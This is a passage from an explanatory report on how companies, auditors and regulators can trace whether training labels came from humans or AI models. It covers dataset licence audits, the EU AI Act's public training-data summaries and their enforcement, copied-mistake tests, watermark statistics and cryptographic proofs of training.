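The audit also found several kinds of quality signal that a single "quality" column would have mixed together. The developers had planted errors in some clips and kept those clips out of the normal training data. Other clips had triggered an automatic alert because the output of speech-recognition software did not match the transcript, and these stayed in. Another signal was a human judgement that a clip sounded natural, which did not show that the accompanying note was right.

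Chang and Zhu work for Blossom AI, and outsiders cannot repeat the audit because the files are private. The audit covers one small collection, so it can't show how common these gaps are. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes training a language model for industrial purchasing, reports similar gaps. Its researchers had not established which training examples corresponded to their illustrative cases, and they lacked the old prompt templates and run details for those cases.

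### Costs and lost records

At 500 bytes per record, the records for the manufacturer's 100,000 labels would take up 50 megabytes, which costs little to store. Staff time costs more, because people have to agree on fields, assign version numbers and keep several programs compatible. NeurIPS reported that few authors provided RAI metadata before it became compulsory, and said they needed clearer instructions for recording provenance.

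Records can also be sensitive. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of synthetic data based on medical histories. Even if the synthetic data is anonymous, a list of the patients behind it would still identify them. The manufacturer's records could reveal which customers complained or how often each reviewer made mistakes. The manufacturer could replace names with codes and store the key separately, so that most staff can trace a label without identifying anyone.

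Even good records can be lost or mismatched when people copy or combine data. Exporting a dataset to a spreadsheet with one column for messages and one for labels removes everything else. If two teams have each numbered their messages from 1, merging their files can attach a record to the wrong message. If the same message has a human label in one file and a machine label in another, a program that removes duplicates by keeping the first copy may discard the human label and all trace of it.

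Format changes create gaps that are easy to miss. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* renamed the field "key_phrase" to "phrase" and kept both names in its data. The change is documented, but a program that searched only for the new name would overlook the older entries. Earlier versions of Croissant Baker dropped a source dataset without warning if the user had not supplied its web address. They also treated the word "false" in quotation marks as true, so a dataset whose author had said it contained no synthetic data could be recorded as containing some. The current version stops and reports an error in both cases.

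The manufacturer can catch many of these losses by testing its records after every merge or conversion. Staff could pick 50 labels at random and try to trace each one back to its message, prompt and model. They should also compare the number of human labels before and after, since a fall would suggest that the step had discarded some.

### Origin and correctness

A label can be wrong even if the record of its origin is complete. Label 48213-A was wrong before the audit, although its record gave an exact model version, a prompt number and a confidence of 98%. In the speech collection, reviewers checked 12 generated notes, one reviewer per note, and changed eight, although the links between notes and recordings were intact. The developers didn't choose these notes at random, so the result doesn't show how many notes were wrong overall.

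The record can also be wrong. Someone who fills in the fields weeks later may guess which prompt was used, so the labelling program should fill them in automatically when each label is made. This works for a model's version and settings, but if a reviewer copied a label from a chatbot, the program would still record the reviewer as the source.

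## What outsiders can learn about label sources

Records like the manufacturer's usually stay inside the company. Researchers, regulators and customers who want to know how a model's training data got its labels must rely on public documentation, disclosures required by law, or tests of the model itself.

### Tracing public datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal researchers, audited 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning text, which contained 1,858 datasets (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). They traced each dataset through its repackaged versions to its original source. They gathered every licence listed for it, then looked for one that its creators had applied to the data and not just to the accompanying code. Volunteers also read roughly 500 papers to find where the text came from.

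They then compared their results with the licences listed on three websites:

| Website | No licence listed | Listing matched the audit | Listing too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The last column includes datasets that had no listed licence even though their creators had restricted their use. Another common cause was that people had mistaken a code licence for a data licence. The audit reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30%.

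A dataset's licence can be a clue to who labelled it, though it doesn't identify them. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and the researchers treated data under those terms as non-commercial. Models had generated about 45% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, compared with about 13% of the others. Overall, models had generated roughly a fifth of the datasets.

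The audit recorded the source of each dataset's text, but it had no field for the source of the labels. A set of human-written reviews with machine labels could therefore count as human data. The researchers also used GPT-4 to label the topics in a sample from each dataset.

A larger audit by Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, covered 3,916 datasets. The amount of synthetic text rose from less than 0.1% of the amount from online encyclopedias in 2020 to 10% by 2024. The most common source of synthetic datasets, at 15% and just ahead of GPT-4, was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", a description too vague for a recall like the manufacturer's.

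Licences also omitted many restrictions that came from the data's sources. Only 21% of the text was in datasets with non-commercial licences, but 99.8% came at least partly from sources that restricted commercial use, often because a company such as OpenAI had set terms for its models' output. Both audits covered only public datasets, so they can't show what companies use privately.

### What the EU requires providers to disclose

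The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the training data for each general-purpose AI model they offer in the EU. The requirement applies to open-source models but not to a classifier that only detects fault reports. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, sets out the required form. The summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment.

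Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data. Providers must state whether they, or someone acting for them, created such data to train the model and, if so, what type it was, such as text or images. They must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it and link to those models' summaries where available. They must also give information about any other models they used to generate it, including unreleased ones.

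The links matter because a labelling model's name doesn't show what the model was trained on. *Tracing the Data Trail* describes this as a second layer of uncertainty about sources.

The section applies when a provider trains a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The Commission gives distillation and AI feedback as examples, so preference labels made by AI count. The section does not cover using AI to "clean or enrich data", such as adding text descriptions to images.

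The Commission doesn't mention class labels on human-written text. The wording suggests that their treatment depends on how the provider uses them:

| Data | Where it probably belongs |
|---|---|
| A model's choices between chatbot answers, used for reinforcement learning | Section 2.5, as AI feedback |
| A model's "fault" labels on human messages, used as the answers another model must learn | Section 2.5, as another model's outputs |
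| A model's quality scores for web pages, used only to remove bad pages | Excluded, as cleaning |
| A model's topic labels, added to articles as background information | Excluded, as enrichment |
| Labels by people whom the provider commissioned | Section 2.6, "Other sources of data" |
| A public dataset that someone else labelled with a model | Section 2.1, with other public datasets |

The second row is an interpretation, and a provider could argue that adding a label only enriches the human text. The boundary is unclear. For example, the Commission names image captions as a form of enrichment, but a model that learns to write captions from machine-written ones is also training directly on another model's outputs.

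Even a complete answer would leave out most of what an auditor needs, because providers don't have to disclose how many labels came from a model, which prompts they used or how many labels people checked. The Commission says it limited the required detail to protect trade secrets. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that providers report whether they used a source but not how much they used it, and that nobody outside the company confirms the answers.

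### Enforcement in late 2026

Models released in the EU since 2 August 2025 must have a summary at release. Older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had the power to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. The Commission says it can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

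The EU AI Office can see more than the public can. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. She argues that this access is not enough, because providers don't have to disclose choices such as when they decided to stop testing. Deciding to stop checking a set of machine labels would be a similar choice.

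The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Office is also investigating whether providers have complied with the summary requirement, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin.

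These investigations may improve the summaries without revealing where particular labels came from. According to the Commission's notice, the AI Office will check whether providers have filled in the template correctly, but not whether they trained on specific works.

### What providers have published

At first, the largest companies published almost nothing in the required form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral released new models in 2025 with only brief descriptions of their training data.

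Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller providers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five on up to 242 points.

In the sections on synthetic and other data, the summaries for Apertus, Bielik and Bria scored 100% for transparency, SmolLM3's scored 60% and Phi-4's scored 9%. SmolLM3's lost points partly because it omitted the field for models on the market and listed those models under the field for models not on the market. A provider could score 100% without revealing much about synthetic data, because the researchers skipped fields that did not apply. The researchers assessed the documents and not the training data, so the scores don't measure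 whether the answers were true.

By late 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries, including many from the largest companies, and had graded 64 of them. All the graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Apertus received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. That list is preliminary, and the lab may have missed some summaries because the EU has no central register.

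### Looking for copied mistakes

Outsiders can also test a model for signs that it learned from another model's labels, such as copied mistakes. Suppose a competitor suspects that a company trained its classifier on a certain model's labels. If the competitor can query both models and has messages with reliable human labels, it can find 50 messages that the labelling model gets wrong and count how many the classifier gets wrong in the same way.

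The competitor also needs some unrelated classifiers for comparison, because some messages are hard for any model. Suppose unrelated classifiers repeat 20% of the mistakes on average, and classifiers trained on the machine labels repeat 40%. If the competitor treats 16 or more repeated mistakes as evidence of copying, it will wrongly accuse 3% of unrelated classifiers and miss 10% of those trained on the labels.

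These error rates depend heavily on how many of the mistakes unrelated classifiers repeat. If they actually repeat 30%, the same rule will wrongly flag 43% of these classifiers. The true rate of repetition can be hard to establish because models from different companies often share mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the 50 mistakes are independent. If 30 of them are about a barbecue's smoky flavour, they may all have the same cause and amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

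Short labels make the test weaker because wrong answers are more likely to match by chance. With two possible labels, any two models that mislabel the same item must give it the same label. With 20, two models that chose wrong labels at random would agree only one time in 19, so a shared mistake would be stronger evidence. Correct labels provide almost no evidence, so a company that removes the labelling model's mistakes before training also removes most of the signs that it used the model.

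A *membership test* tries to determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule this out. Even a perfect test would show only that the company had used a message, not who had labelled it.

### Watermarks in training text

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's output. In one common design, a secret key is used to divide the possible next tokens into two equal groups, "green" and "red", with a new division for each token. Green tokens are then made slightly more likely to be chosen. About half the tokens in ordinary text are green by chance, so a higher share suggests a watermark.

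Suppose 60% of the tokens in watermarked text are green. A 25-token passage would then have 15 green tokens, a count that ordinary text would match or exceed 21% of the time. That chance falls to 2.8% for 60 green tokens out of 100, and to less than one in a billion for 600 out of 1,000.

A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a weaker version of the pattern. To detect it, a tester needs the secret key, or help from the company that holds it, and a large amount of text from the trained model. The strength of the evidence is:

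z = 2 × (green share − ½) × √(number of tokens)

If the tester requires a z of at least 4, the test will wrongly flag a model without the pattern about once in 30,000 times. If the trained model's text is 51% green, the tester would detect the pattern half the time with 40,000 tokens and about 98% of the time with 90,000. These figures assume that each token is independent evidence, so the tester must count each repeated phrase only once.

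The method also works only if the labelling model had a watermark. Akgül and colleagues cite studies in which attackers removed watermarks or stole the means of producing them. Someone with a stolen key could add the watermark to other text and make an innocent company look guilty.

A watermark is of little use for single-class labels. The manufacturer's classifier returns only "fault" or "no fault", so a tester has no free text to examine. The labels also leave little room for a hidden pattern. The labelling model marks about 3% of messages as faults, so each label carries on average only 0.19 bits of information (a fair coin toss carries one bit), and the message largely determines which label is right.

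The labelling model's owner could watermark the labels by changing some of them. A classifier trained on the labels would mostly average out random changes, as it does with other random errors. Changing every label on a certain kind of message would leave a clear trace but give customers bad labels. Watermarks are more promising when the labelling model writes a reason for each label and the trained model learns to write reasons too.

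### Cryptographic proofs of training

After a model is trained, outsiders can use either kind of test to try to reconstruct what happened during training. Akgül and colleagues propose that developers instead prove how they trained the model. Before training, the developer publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the contents of the dataset without revealing them. During training, a program produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets outsiders check a calculation without seeing the private data behind it. The proof would show that the released model came from a specific public starting model, the committed data and the declared training method.

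The system can also enforce quotas. For example, a developer could prove that no more than 20% of the training examples came from a source listed as machine-labelled.

The proof is 4–6 megabytes and can be checked in less than a fifth of a second. Producing it takes about 17–31 seconds for each training step, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days if done one at a time. The method also uses approximations that made the model slightly worse at predicting text. It covers only fine-tuning with methods such as LoRA, not training a large model from scratch. The paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so other researchers should reproduce its results before anyone relies on them.

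Even a sound proof would not show that the developer had recorded the source of each label correctly.
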